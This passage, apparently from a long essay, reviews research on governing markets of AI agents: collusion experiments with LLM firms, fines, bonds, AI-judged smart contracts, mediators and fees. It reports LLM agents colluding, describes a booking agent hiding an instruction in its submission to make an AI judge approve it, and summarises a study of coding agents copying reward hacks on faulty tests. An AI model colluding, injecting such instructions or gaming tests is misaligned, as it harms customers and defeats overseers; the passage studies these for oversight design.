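Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the game under three conditions. In the first, nothing restrained the firms. In the second, each agent's instructions prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and warned that somebody might be monitoring. In the third, the Oracle and the Controller enforced the rulebook. The researchers used three small models from 2025 (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash), pairing each with a copy of itself and with each of the others. They ran each of the six pairings 15 times per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

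They graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). The grade depended on how far each firm specialised in one good and how far one firm dominated the market for each good, compared with the competitive outcome.

| | No restraint | Written prohibition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
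| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Firms' total profit, in dollars | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, to between 1.53 and 2.07. The written prohibition had small and inconsistent effects. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). Mixing models from different companies made no clear difference.

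The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, suspended firms 12 times, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. The Controller also turned down 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern had not lasted long enough, so the published rules limited the Controller as well as the firms.

### Whether the fines did the work

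The improvement is large and consistent, but the enforcer monitored much of what the researchers scored. Two of the Oracle's four warning signs were concentration and specialisation, and firms received notices telling them to "diversify across commodities". An agent could score well by following that advice, even if it had not begun to compete.

Firms could recover their standing only if the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index was 0.65 or lower, and the agents may have aimed for this threshold. With the costs given above, competition produces an index of about 0.54 for each good. Under enforcement, concentration averaged 18 per cent above that level, or about 0.63. This is consistent with agents aiming for the threshold, but the match may be a coincidence.

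Concentration is also a poor guide to what customers pay. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the firms in the original study often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. If both firms specialise in opposite goods this way, each good sells for 57.50 dollars, nearly 6 dollars less than under competition, and neither firm earns more than it would by competing. This would still count as severe collusion under the grading scheme because the firms are so specialised. An enforcer that fined them into making equal amounts of both goods would raise production costs and could raise prices. Consumer surplus, which Lin and colleagues measured, would be a better test of whether the enforcer helped anyone.

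The drop in the firms' profits does not settle the matter, since some of it is simply the money they paid in fines.

The notices and the fines were also introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The deterrence condition gives some idea of what the fines could have done alone. Dividing the market earns each firm 356 dollars more per round than competing. A fine of 35 per cent of the 1,800-dollar profit is 630 dollars, which deters only if the firm expects it in at least 56 per cent of rounds. A fine of 100 per cent deters if the firm expects it in at least one round in five.

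One sample notice suggests that penalties could be too small to make collusion unprofitable. The notice, issued to a firm in round 25, listed a penalty rate of 100 per cent, but the firm's most recent penalty dated from round 11 and its penalties totalled 3,028 dollars. Perfect market division over the previous 24 rounds would have earned it about 8,500 dollars more than competition. The firm may not have colluded in every round, and one notice is weak evidence about the average firm. But an agent that had compared these amounts would have had no financial reason to stop colluding, which makes it more likely that the notices themselves helped reduce collusion.

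Garra's experiment comes closer to separating the effect of a penalty from that of a warning. Two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 repeatedly set prices, with instructions that emphasised profit. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, they averaged 0.57. A warning that the market was monitored lowered the average to 0.24. When the agents received no warning but a hidden regulator subtracted a penalty from the profits they saw, the average was 0.08. The agents' plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, so a penalty can evidently work even when agents are unaware of the regulator.

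Garra's hidden penalty was much easier to learn from than a real fine because it charged the agents their expected damages in every period, whereas a real enforcer catches some offences and misses others. Garra also had only seven runs per condition. Different instructions, which mentioned that a lower price would usually sell more, brought the average down to −0.17 without any regulator. The wording of a firm's private instructions had a larger effect than the penalty, and a market's enforcer cannot normally choose that wording.

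Fines did not always help. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a similar pricing game in which a language model acted as "warden" and decided the fines. The firms' extra profit, on a scale where 1 is the monopoly level, fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, a difference well within the margin of error. The fines were probably too small. Collusion had raised each firm's profit from 22.30 to 27.36 a period, so about 18 per cent of the profit came from colluding. The warden's fines generally took a few per cent, too little to cancel that gain even if they were certain to be imposed. Idowu and colleagues cite a study in which collusion among simpler learning programs fell towards zero as the penalty rose, which fits this explanation.

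The same pricing game suggests that profit is an unreliable measure of success. When the researchers told a small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion, the firms' extra profit fell by more than half, but the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90 dollars. The agents priced badly, which left both them and their customers worse off. GPT-5.4 responded better to such instructions. The written prohibition in the Cournot experiment may therefore have failed partly because the models were small, and its failure is weak evidence that leading models of late 2026 would ignore such a prohibition.

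The Cournot market also made enforcement easy because it had only two firms and every unit they sold was on record. A suspended firm couldn't return under another name, and no new firm could enter. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the enforcer's settings by testing several versions in the same market, but fixed the design before the final runs. They accept that more firms, private contracts or direct messages between firms might change the result. Researchers have also tried this kind of regulator in a barter market. The Cournot experiment assumed an honest enforcer, but a dishonest one could use the same powers to ruin a firm of its choosing.

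With so few firms, even an honest enforcer can do harm by suspending one of them. The remaining firm becomes a monopolist in both goods during the suspension. It would earn the most by charging $72.50 for its cheaper good and $77.50 for the other, both above the $70 the cartel charged. Becker drew a similar distinction between fines, which do society little harm because somebody else receives the money, and punishments such as prison, which also burden people who did nothing wrong. In a market with few sellers, an enforcer should use every available fine before it suspends anyone.

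### Bonds

Fines are useless against an agent whose owner has no money or cannot be found. A bond avoids this problem because the enforcer already holds the money. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose bonds for agents that take on high-risk tasks:

1. Before accepting a task, the agent pays the bond into an account that a program controls.
2. The bond stays there while the agent works.
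3. An independent AI overseer examines the agent's conduct.
4. If the overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the program sends the bond to the victim or to an insurance pool. Otherwise the agent gets it back.

If an agent has posted a bond, nobody has to sue its owner, and the agent loses the money even if it planned to cheat and change its name. The bond must be large enough to meet the deterrence condition for all the tasks it covers together. An agent with a single bond of 250 euros could cheat ten customers of 100 euros each on the same day. It would gain 1,000 euros and lose at most 250, so even certain detection would not deter it. If each task needs its own 250-euro bond, a firm with 1,000 open bookings has to lock up 250,000 euros, which is easier for large firms than for newcomers.

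Mistakes by the overseer make bonds less effective. If it wrongly takes an honest agent's bond with probability e, honesty also has an expected cost, and the condition becomes

(p − e)S ≥ g.

A bond of 250 euros deters an agent from cheating for a gain of 100 euros only if cheating raises its chance of losing the bond by at least 40 percentage points. Wrongful findings also drive honest firms away. If the overseer wrongly takes the bond on one booking in twenty, an honest firm loses an average of 12.50 euros per booking, and a firm that earns 10 euros per booking will leave the market. A larger bond strengthens deterrence but makes these mistakes more expensive.

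### Automatic contracts and the AI judge

An automatic contract, usually called a smart contract, is a program that holds money and pays it out when certain conditions are met. Tomašev and colleagues would write a task's limits into the contract along with its price, including how much computing power the agent may use and which data it must not touch. The Lisbon booking could work like this:

1. The traveller's agent pays 900 euros into the contract, and the booking agent adds its bond.
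2. The booking agent submits a hotel confirmation.
3. The contract checks what a simple program can check, for example that the confirmation arrived before the deadline and the price is within the limit.
4. An AI judge receives the confirmation and the terms, and returns a verdict of pass or fail.
5. After a pass, the contract pays the booking agent and releases its bond. After a fail, it withholds the payment and alerts the market's overseers.

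The judge is necessary because a simple program can compare two dates but cannot tell whether a room is "quiet and close to the station". The program also cannot check what happens in Lisbon, so someone outside the contract must supply even plain facts, such as whether the hotel has a reservation in the traveller's name.

Relying on a judge brings back the trusted party that automatic contracts are often meant to replace. Neither side can refuse to pay once the verdict is in, but whoever controls the judge decides who gets the money. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote, where they say that judges must come from independent bodies, undergo strict performance tests and be protected against manipulation.

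Manipulation is a serious risk, because the judge has to read material that one of the parties supplies. A dishonest booking agent could hide an instruction in its confirmation telling the judge to approve the booking, just as a hotel's web page can mislead a visiting agent. If the trick works once, it may work on every contract that uses the same judge, and the contracts will pay out before anyone notices.

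An AI judge may be unable to answer some questions even when nobody is trying to fool it. The bond scheme requires a finding of malice or negligence, and an obvious place to look for malice is the agent's written reasoning. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports an experiment that altered a small model's internal activity so that its pricing ranged from nearly competitive to highly collusive. A second model read the reasoning and put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent across the whole range. None of the seven judge models tested could track the change in behaviour. A judge can decide more reliably whether the hotel has the booking than what the agent intended.

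A pass-or-fail verdict is also a poor fit for many disputes. If the hotel provides three good nights and one in a noisy room, full payment and no payment are both wrong. The contract could allow partial payments, but the judge would then have more to decide. It could also hold the money for a week so that the loser can appeal, but that would require a second judge to hear the appeal.

The market could also require a bond from the judge. If the judge rules on contracts worth 900,000 euros a week and has deposited 50,000, someone who stood to gain from its rulings could offer its operator 60,000 for a week of favourable verdicts. The operator would profit even if it was certain to lose the bond. A larger bond would make bribery more expensive, but somebody would still have to decide whether the judge had ruled dishonestly.

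## Enforcement by the traders compared with a regulator

If someone can bribe the judge of a contract, traders may prefer to penalise cheats themselves. Field researchers have repeatedly found groups sharing a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system that promised to limit their use and kept the promise without outside enforcement. Political theorists often assume that people will break such promises unless an outside authority enforces them. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this assumption in laboratory experiments. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not penalise anyone. Others could penalise one another but not talk. The remaining groups talked once and could then penalise one another repeatedly.

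In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom (2009) reported that communication alone led people to harvest less and jointly earn more, although theory predicted that unenforceable promises would have no effect. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that communication was more effective than penalties in a later computer experiment by her group. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work lists as a major finding that many people would pay out of their own pockets to punish free-riders, who benefit from other people's restraint without showing any.

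That willingness is surprising because of the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone prefers that somebody else pay to punish. Suppose a booking agent cheats, and 20 travellers' agents would each save 5 euros if someone deterred the cheating. Punishing the booking agent costs 10 euros. The group would save 100 euros by spending 10, but whichever agent paid would lose 5 euros overall. If all 20 wait for another to act, nobody punishes the cheat.

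### Whether AI agents pay to punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether AI agents would bear this cost. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Each agent received 20 tokens and could put any number into its group's pool. The researchers multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven agents shared one pool, each token contributed was worth 1.6 to the group but only about 0.23 to the agent that gave it. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

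Models without special training in reasoning contributed between 14 and 19 tokens on average. OpenAI's early reasoning models, from the o1 and o3-mini families, contributed between 5 and 13, and o1-mini gave five tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its decisions. People in an earlier version of the game contributed about 18. They also punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse.

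Leaving out the reasoning step no longer makes a model cooperative. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models nearly always chose the selfish action in one-off games, with or without reasoning. Part of this change may come from the instructions, since Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal. Agents in a market will usually have instructions closer to those in *CoopEval*, because they work for a principal who wants a good deal.

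### Eight arrangements for one market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared enforcement by traders with enforcement by a regulator in the same simulated market. Its 18 agents all ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3 and were told to maximise their own gain, with no duty to cooperate. Each agent could make one of three goods, with six agents per good, and lost 1 point for each unit it made. It earned points only by consuming the other two goods, at 3 points per unit, so it had to barter with its seven to nine neighbours. A fifth of all stock spoiled each round, which discouraged hoarding.

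A one-for-one swap earned each side 2 points. An agent could also take its partner's unit and deliver nothing. It then had a unit worth 3 points and still held its own, while the victim had lost the point it spent on production.

The market ran for 200 rounds, the first 50 with only the original agents. Ng and Shen then added scripted cheats that took goods and never delivered any. Four entered at round 51, four more at round 101 and eight at round 151, after which 16 of the 34 traders were cheats. Agents could send private messages and public warnings under all eight arrangements. The table shows the points earned by the average honest trader.

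| Arrangement | How it worked | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carried out trades that agents handed over to it | 359 | 407 | 1556 |
| Changing partners | Agents could cut ties with cheats and seek new partners, using public scores | 339 | 336 | 1352 |
| Regulator | A program warned, fined and then suspended agents that crossed fixed thresholds | 318 | 319 | 1288 |
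| Communication only | Agents had messages but no formal tools | 318 | 283 | 1209 |
| Contracts | Two agents could sign a contract with a penalty of 6 points for breaking it | 271 | 287 | 1130 |
| Reputation | Everyone saw a score based on each agent's past trades | 283 | 256 | 1105 |
| Complaints court | A victim could pay 1 point to file a complaint; a guilty agent paid 5 and the victim received 3 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
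| Paid punishment | An agent could anonymously spend 1 point to cost another agent 3 | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Communication alone did better than four of the seven formal arrangements. With only communication, honest traders earned just 11 per cent less in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, even though nearly half the traders were then cheats. Each agent could check its own record with every past partner, and victims could warn everyone else. This fits Ostrom's findings about communication, and it means an enforcer has to improve on traders who already protect themselves fairly well.

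Traders under the regulator, which Ng and Shen adapted from the governance graph, earned more than traders with communication only, but only after the cheats arrived. Before that, both groups earned 318 points. In the last 50 rounds, the regulated traders earned 319 points and the others earned 283. The regulator penalised agents that cheated in more than 40 per cent of their recent trades or repeatedly cheated the same partner. It also penalised agents that produced or traded too little, and so interfered with choices that a market normally leaves to its participants.

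Wealth was much more equal under the regulator than under mediation. Ng and Shen measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one trader has everything. It was 0.068 under the regulator and 0.221 under mediation. Doubling the coefficient gives the average gap between two traders as a share of the mean, which comes to about 175 points under the regulator and 690 under mediation. If totals were spread evenly around the mean, the poorest trader would have finished with roughly 1,025 points under the regulator and 525 under mediation. A designer who cared most about the worst-off trader might reasonably choose the regulator.

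### Why the other arrangements did badly

Ng and Shen blame the failure of paid punishment on second-order free-riding, but that cannot be the whole explanation, and the power to punish seems to have done harm itself. If nobody had paid to punish, the market would have worked like the one with communication only. Instead, honest traders earned 41 per cent less than in that market over the first 50 rounds, before any scripted cheat had entered. They may have punished one another, which destroys 4 points each time, or traded less because they feared anonymous attacks.

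The results for the complaints court are similarly puzzling. Nobody used it, which Ng and Shen attribute to the filing fee and the fine for false complaints. But a victim with a valid complaint paid 1 point and received 3, and the adjudicator could check the claim against a public record. An unused court also should not have reduced the traders' earnings, yet they earned much less than traders who could only communicate.

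The poor result for reputation has a likelier cause in the scoring formula:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for a completed trade and 0 for cheating. Every agent began with a perfect score of 1. A newly arrived cheat therefore still had 0.9 after its first theft, and needed seven thefts in a row to fall below 0.5. Friedman and Resnick's advice to distrust newcomers until they have a record would have protected the traders better.

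Contracts failed mainly because few agents used them. Agents with contracts completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 for those with communication only. They rejected or ignored about 1,450 of the 4,817 contracts proposed, and broke 21 per cent of those that came due. But broken contracts should not have made honest traders poorer. A victim that had delivered one unit lost 1 point in production costs and collected a penalty of 6, so it ended up better off than if its partner had kept the contract. The number of trades is also a poor guide to how well a market works. Agents with contracts completed about a fifth as many trades as those with communication only, but earned just 7 per cent less.

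### What the winning mediator centralised

A mediator is a neutral party that carries out a trade for those who hand it over. In Ng and Shen's market it worked as follows:

1. At the start, agents proposed rules for the mediator and voted on them. The rules stated what it would do if both sides of a trade used it, and what it would do if only one did. It could carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference between unequal offers, or cancel.
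2. For each trade, each side decided whether to use the mediator.
3. If both sides did, the mediator applied the agreed rule, and neither could take the other's goods without delivering its own.

Even a selfish agent has good reason to use a well-designed mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the games Tewolde and colleagues used, two players who cooperate get 2 points each and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without a mediator, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

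A mediator could cooperate on behalf of both players if both use it, but cheat on behalf of a player who uses it alone. If the other player uses the mediator, a player earns 2 by using it too and only 1 by cheating, because the mediator then cheats back. If the other player acts directly, using the mediator earns the same as cheating, which is 1 if the other player cheats and 3 if they cooperate. A player therefore never does worse by using the mediator than by cheating, and two players who use it get the cooperative result.

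Ng and Shen's traders sent 58 per cent of their trades through the mediator. None of the direct trades between honest agents ended in cheating. Ng and Shen suggest that the option of mediation deterred cheating in these trades too, though agents may simply have traded directly with partners they already trusted.

The mediator was itself a centre, since everyone who used it depended on one program to carry out their trades, so its success does not show that a market can do without one. Only the execution of trades was centralised. The traders still set prices, chose partners, voted on the mediator's rules and decided whether to use it. The second most successful method, changing partners, also relied on scores that the simulation calculated from complete and accurate records. Cheats in the simulation kept the same identity throughout, which real cheats might not.

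The ranking is tentative because Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, with a single model. The 5 per cent difference between changing partners and the regulator could easily be due to chance. Traders with reputation scores earned 11 per cent less than traders without them even in the first 50 rounds, when there were no scripted cheats to expose. That gap may also be partly due to chance.

The mediator charged nothing and could not be corrupted, unlike a real one. A charge of about 1.7 points per trader per round would have cancelled its lead over communication alone. It also exchanged standard goods inside a simulation, where one program could complete both halves of a swap. A mediator for hotel bookings would have to check facts outside the program, such as whether the room existed, as the AI judge of an automatic contract does. Ng and Shen then replaced the scripted cheats with language-model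 saboteurs and refined the saboteurs' instructions over several attempts. The most damaging version reduced honest traders' total by 13 per cent but did not stop trade.

### Other tests of mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues also found that mediation worked well, but contracts did even better. They had six models play four games under different arrangements, and scored the results so that 0 meant everyone cheated and 1 meant everyone cooperated:

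| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with new partners each round | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Contracts probably did so much better in *CoopEval* than in Ng and Shen's market because of how agents made them. Its players proposed contracts and voted for one, and if they all accepted the winner, its payments applied automatically. Ng and Shen's traders had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each deal, and could always trade without one. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, cautions that the scores apply to the particular versions tested, and that other versions of reputation or contracts could change the ranking.

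Reputation did poorly in both studies. In *CoopEval*, agents cheated most partners who had cheated in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, so a good record brought an agent little benefit. Giving agents more information, including the histories of a partner's former partners, lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.23.

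Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most. The average score fell to 0.02 with no mechanism but rose to at least 0.99 with repeated play, mediation or contracts, because the models that cooperated under those rules earned more. Competition among agents can therefore strengthen or destroy cooperation, depending on the rules.

Central execution can help even when nobody can cheat. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) gave four buyers and four sellers fixed private values and costs, and changed only the rules of trade. In one version, a program collected sealed offers and matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The traders, which ran on four different models, achieved 88.6 per cent of the possible gains. When the program instead paired them at random and each side made one proposal, they achieved 56.4 per cent.

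Random pairing accounts for part of that difference. With the values Chupilkin used, completely honest traders in random pairs could expect about 84 per cent of the possible gains, because some would meet the wrong partner. The rest of the loss came from pairs that could have traded profitably but made incompatible offers. The matching program let each trader choose its own price, so central execution supported decentralised choice.

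### Gaps that contracts cannot close

Mediators and contracts can enforce only what someone can specify and verify. Suppose a hotel has building work one time in four. When it does, moving the traveller elsewhere is worth 100 euros to her, and the extra search costs the booking agent 20. The agent can tell from recent reviews whether a search is worthwhile, but no judge can verify what it knew. A considerate agent would search only when necessary. Compared with that, a contract that always requires the search wastes 20 euros three times in four, an average of 15 euros per booking, and one that never requires it loses a net 80 euros one time in four, an average of 20.

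Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, prove a general version of this result. Let W* be the highest total benefit possible in a given situation, and W(M) the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in a stable outcome under a set of rules M. The average loss is

Δ(M) = average of [W* − W(M)] over all situations.

By the theorem, Δ(M) is greater than zero for every set of rules M that cannot distinguish certain situations. Its central assumption is that, whatever the rules, there is some chance of a situation in which none of the best outcomes is stable. The conclusion follows almost immediately from this assumption, because agents must fall short of the best outcomes in those situations and cannot make up the loss in others.

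The theorem's importance therefore depends on how often its assumption holds. Huang and colleagues accept that it fails if contracts can cover everything relevant, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* claims that no "common" mechanism can remove the loss, where the earlier version had "realistic". The theorem limits what anyone should expect from better rules, but it applies equally to a regulator and to traders who police themselves, so it does not favour either.

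In their experiments, agents played a prisoner's dilemma with an extra choice between high and low effort. They could write a contract that a program then enforced, but the contract could not cover effort. Agents instructed to be selfish cooperated openly in 82 per cent of games but reached the best joint outcome in only 39 per cent, because they often chose low effort. Agents told to maximise the group's total payoff reached that outcome almost every time, with or without a contract.

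Agents that received neither of those two extreme instructions reached the best outcome in 9 per cent of games without an agreement, 87 per cent with an enforced contract, and 89 per cent with a written agreement that they knew nobody would enforce. Like Ostrom's participants, they gained a great deal from promises alone. But the selfish agents reached the best outcome in only 10 per cent of games with an unenforced agreement. In a market open to strangers, some may not keep their agreements, and Huang and colleagues warn that even one selfish agent can ruin a cooperative group.

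### Cheating that spreads between agents

Policing by peers also requires most peers to stay honest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how one agent's cheating affects others. He gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. He told them not to write code to get round the tests, and to report any task they could not complete.

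Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. Agents working alone broke the rule 7 per cent of the time. In teams with a shared record of past work, 4 per cent of agents cheated when the record contained only honest work, and 94 per cent cheated when it contained a teammate's dishonest work that the system had accepted.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 per cent of the agents that then saw the cheating code in the record also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

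Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they acted early. Their warnings held cheating in the networks to 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without warnings. In small teams, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning when the system had given no verdict on the code, but 82 per cent cheated after the same warning when the system had already accepted it.

If agents in markets behave this way, peer enforcement could weaken as cheating spreads, because each success would lead some potential enforcers to cheat too. Public records help traders see whom to avoid, but they might make this problem worse because they can also show how a trick works.

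However, the evidence for this comes from programming teams, where cheating was the only way to pass and did not harm the agents that saw it. Under mediation, Ng and Shen's honest traders did not cheat one another in direct trades, although scripted cheats surrounded them. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Even in Vaid's networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

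Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after hidden tests, and that warnings reach a team before acceptance. The nearest equivalent in a market is to delay payment until other traders have had time to object. That would make peers' warnings more useful, but someone would have to hold the money until then.

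## Taxes, limits and emergency halts

Fines, bonds and warnings from other traders deter agents from breaking rules. An agent that asks a Lisbon guesthouse for a quote breaks no rule, but if 5,000 agents ask in the same minute, they can crash its booking system. Each agent gets the whole benefit of its own request but bears almost none of the cost to everyone else. Economists call this cost a negative externality.

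Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that an authority should charge for such harm. This "Pigouvian tax" dominated economists' thinking about pollution for the next half-century, according to Weitzman's *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018). The authority sets a price for the harm, and each participant decides whether its action is worth that price, as with a toll on a crowded road.

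### A fee for cluttering a shared database

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a database that many agents search and add to. If one agent fills it with near-copies of existing entries, everyone else's searches become slower and less accurate. They propose charging a fee for each new entry, which a program would set based on how similar the entry is to existing ones.

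Suppose booking agents share a database of notes about hotels. Each added entry raises the cost of 2,000 later searches by 0.005 cents each, or 10 cents in total. An entry containing entirely new information also gives other agents 10 cents of benefit, which shrinks in proportion to how much of the entry is repetition. An entry that is 95 per cent redundant therefore does 9.5 cents of net harm, and one that is 20 per cent redundant does 2 cents. The fee for each entry should equal its net harm.

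Suppose 1,000 agents a day each want to store an entry that is 95 per cent redundant. Storing it is worth 3 cents to 900 of them and 15 cents to the other 100, who need the facts in a special format. Without a fee, all of them store it. With a fee of 9.5 cents, the 900 stop, which saves 900 × (9.5 − 3) cents, or 58.50 euros a day. The other 100 pay the fee. A ban on redundant entries would save the same amount but also stop those 100, which would lose 100 × (15 − 9.5) cents, or 5.50 euros a day.

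To set this fee, the operator must know how many searches an entry affects, how much each search loses, and how much the new information is worth to others. The operator doesn't need to know which agents value storage at 3 cents and which at 15, so the local knowledge Hayek described stays with the agents.

Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The use of standards and prices for environment protection*, pointed out that the right tax equals the net damage from one more unit of the taxed activity, which is usually difficult to measure. They suggested choosing an acceptable standard, then adjusting the charge until people meet the standard. A database operator could likewise decide how much duplication to tolerate and raise the fee each week until agents stay within that limit.

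Similarity is also an imperfect measure of harm. A second report that a hotel is fraudulent may closely resemble the first but still be valuable as confirmation. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating the value of information. An agent could also reword a copied note until the program rated it as new.

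### Small charges on every interaction

Sending a message costs an agent almost nothing, so it can haggle by making huge numbers of offers, check a rival's prices many times a second, or probe other agents for weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a tiny tax on each interaction, modelled on the financial transaction taxes that the economist James Tobin championed in the 1970s. They say such a tax has risks but do not specify them.

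The main risk is that the tax also discourages useful searching. If hotel prices are spread evenly over a range R and an agent already has n quotes, one more quote lowers the best price by an average of

R/((n + 1)(n + 2)).

A charge of 1 cent per request hardly affects a buyer comparing rooms whose prices vary by 100 euros. Even the 99th quote saves slightly more than a cent on average, while a flood of a million requests would cost its sender 10,000 euros. But agents also buy very cheap things, such as an exchange-rate lookup. If prices for that vary by only 2 cents, a second quote saves an average of a third of a cent, which is less than the charge, so the agent will buy from the first seller it finds. Agents in the Magentic Marketplace experiments already accepted first offers too readily, and a flat charge would give them a good reason to do so.

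A more selective charge would apply only to agents that send many requests and rarely buy. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), which advised the two main US market regulators, considered a similar fee for traders who place and cancel huge numbers of orders. It observed that some concentrated markets impose such fees, but that no single American stock exchange could do so in practice because trading was split among so many. It therefore suggested a uniform fee across all exchanges, while acknowledging that some strategies have valid reasons for frequent cancellations. An agent marketplace would also have difficulty imposing a fee alone, because agents that send many requests could move to a marketplace that charged nothing.

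Charges that apply to all agents might also restrain an arms race. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal assistants haggle ever faster because each user wants the best deal. If both sides double their rounds of haggling, much of the extra computing may give neither an advantage. But some of it may lead to agreements that suit both users better, and a tax per message would discourage that useful haggling too.

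### When a limit works better than a fee

An authority can also limit an activity directly. If it knew everything, it could achieve the same result with a fee or a limit. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares how well they work when the authority is unsure how much it costs people to cut back. The authority needs the same facts to choose the right fee as the right limit, so Weitzman rejected the common view that prices require less information. Under a fee, people cut back until avoiding another unit would cost more than the fee, so the authority can't be sure how much of the activity will remain. A limit fixes that amount but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain.

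Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a fee over a limit is

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″).

The symbols have these meanings:

- Δ is the expected gain from using a fee instead of a limit, so a negative value favours the limit;
- σ² is the mean squared error in the authority's estimate of marginal cost, the cost of cutting back by one more unit;
- C″, a positive number, is how fast marginal cost rises as people cut back further;
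- B″, a negative number, is how fast the benefit of cutting back by one more unit changes, so a large negative value means that the benefit drops sharply once people have cut back enough.

The fee is better if C″ is larger than the size of B″, and the limit is better if it is smaller.

Suppose a booking platform wants agents to hold back 10,000 requests a second at busy times. Let the unit be 1,000 requests a second, with costs and benefits in euros per hour. Each further unit held back costs the agents 4 euros more than the last, so C″ is 4. The platform's estimate of marginal cost is 4 euros too high or 4 euros too low with equal probability, so σ² is 16. A fee will lead agents to hold back either 11,000 or 9,000 requests a second, while a limit will make them hold back exactly 10,000.

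If the platform has plenty of spare capacity, missing the target does little harm. With B″ at −1,

Δ = 16 × (−1)/32 + 16/8 = −0.5 + 2 = 1.5.

The fee is better by 1.50 euros an hour. It saves the agents 2 euros on average, because they cut back more when doing so is cheap and less when it is expensive. Missing the target costs only 0.50 euros.

If the platform is close to crashing, the last few requests matter much more. With B″ at −12,

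Δ = 16 × (−12)/32 + 16/8 = −6 + 2 = −4.

The limit is now better by 4 euros an hour. Weitzman's example of such a case is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest aircraft, but it might attract too few, so he would order the right number directly.

The harm from a runaway cascade rises steeply in this way. Suppose each agent creates m new agents on average. If m is below 1, the expected total of an agent and all its descendants is 1/(1 − m), which is 10 when m is 0.9 and 100 when m is 0.99. Once m reaches 1, the expected total is unbounded. A fee meant to hold m at 0.95 would therefore fail to bound the total if it left m at 1.05, whereas a cap on the total number of agents works even if the authority misjudges how much owners will pay.

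Weitzman showed that fees also do better when many participants have independent costs, because the authority's errors partly cancel out. If 100 independent agents shared the cutback in the near-crash example, a fee would be 1.94 euros better than separate quotas, instead of 4 euros worse. Part of that gain comes from having the agents that can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting, which tradeable quotas would also achieve. But if all 100 run on one model and respond identically, the authority's errors do not cancel out, and the limit is again better by 4 euros. The simulated commuters who crowded onto one road suggest that a market of similar agents needs hard limits more than a market with the same number of people does.

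An authority can combine prices with quantity limits. Weitzman noted in 2018 that a price with a floor and a ceiling on quantity does at least as well as either instrument alone. A platform could charge for requests in ordinary conditions and refuse them above a fixed number. Weitzman (2019) found in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that when several jurisdictions with independent uncertainties regulate separately, each does best by comparing the slopes of its own costs and benefits. Different markets could therefore reasonably choose different instruments, though what is best for one may harm its neighbours.

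### Gates, compartments and caps

Tomašev and colleagues propose several kinds of limit for agent markets:

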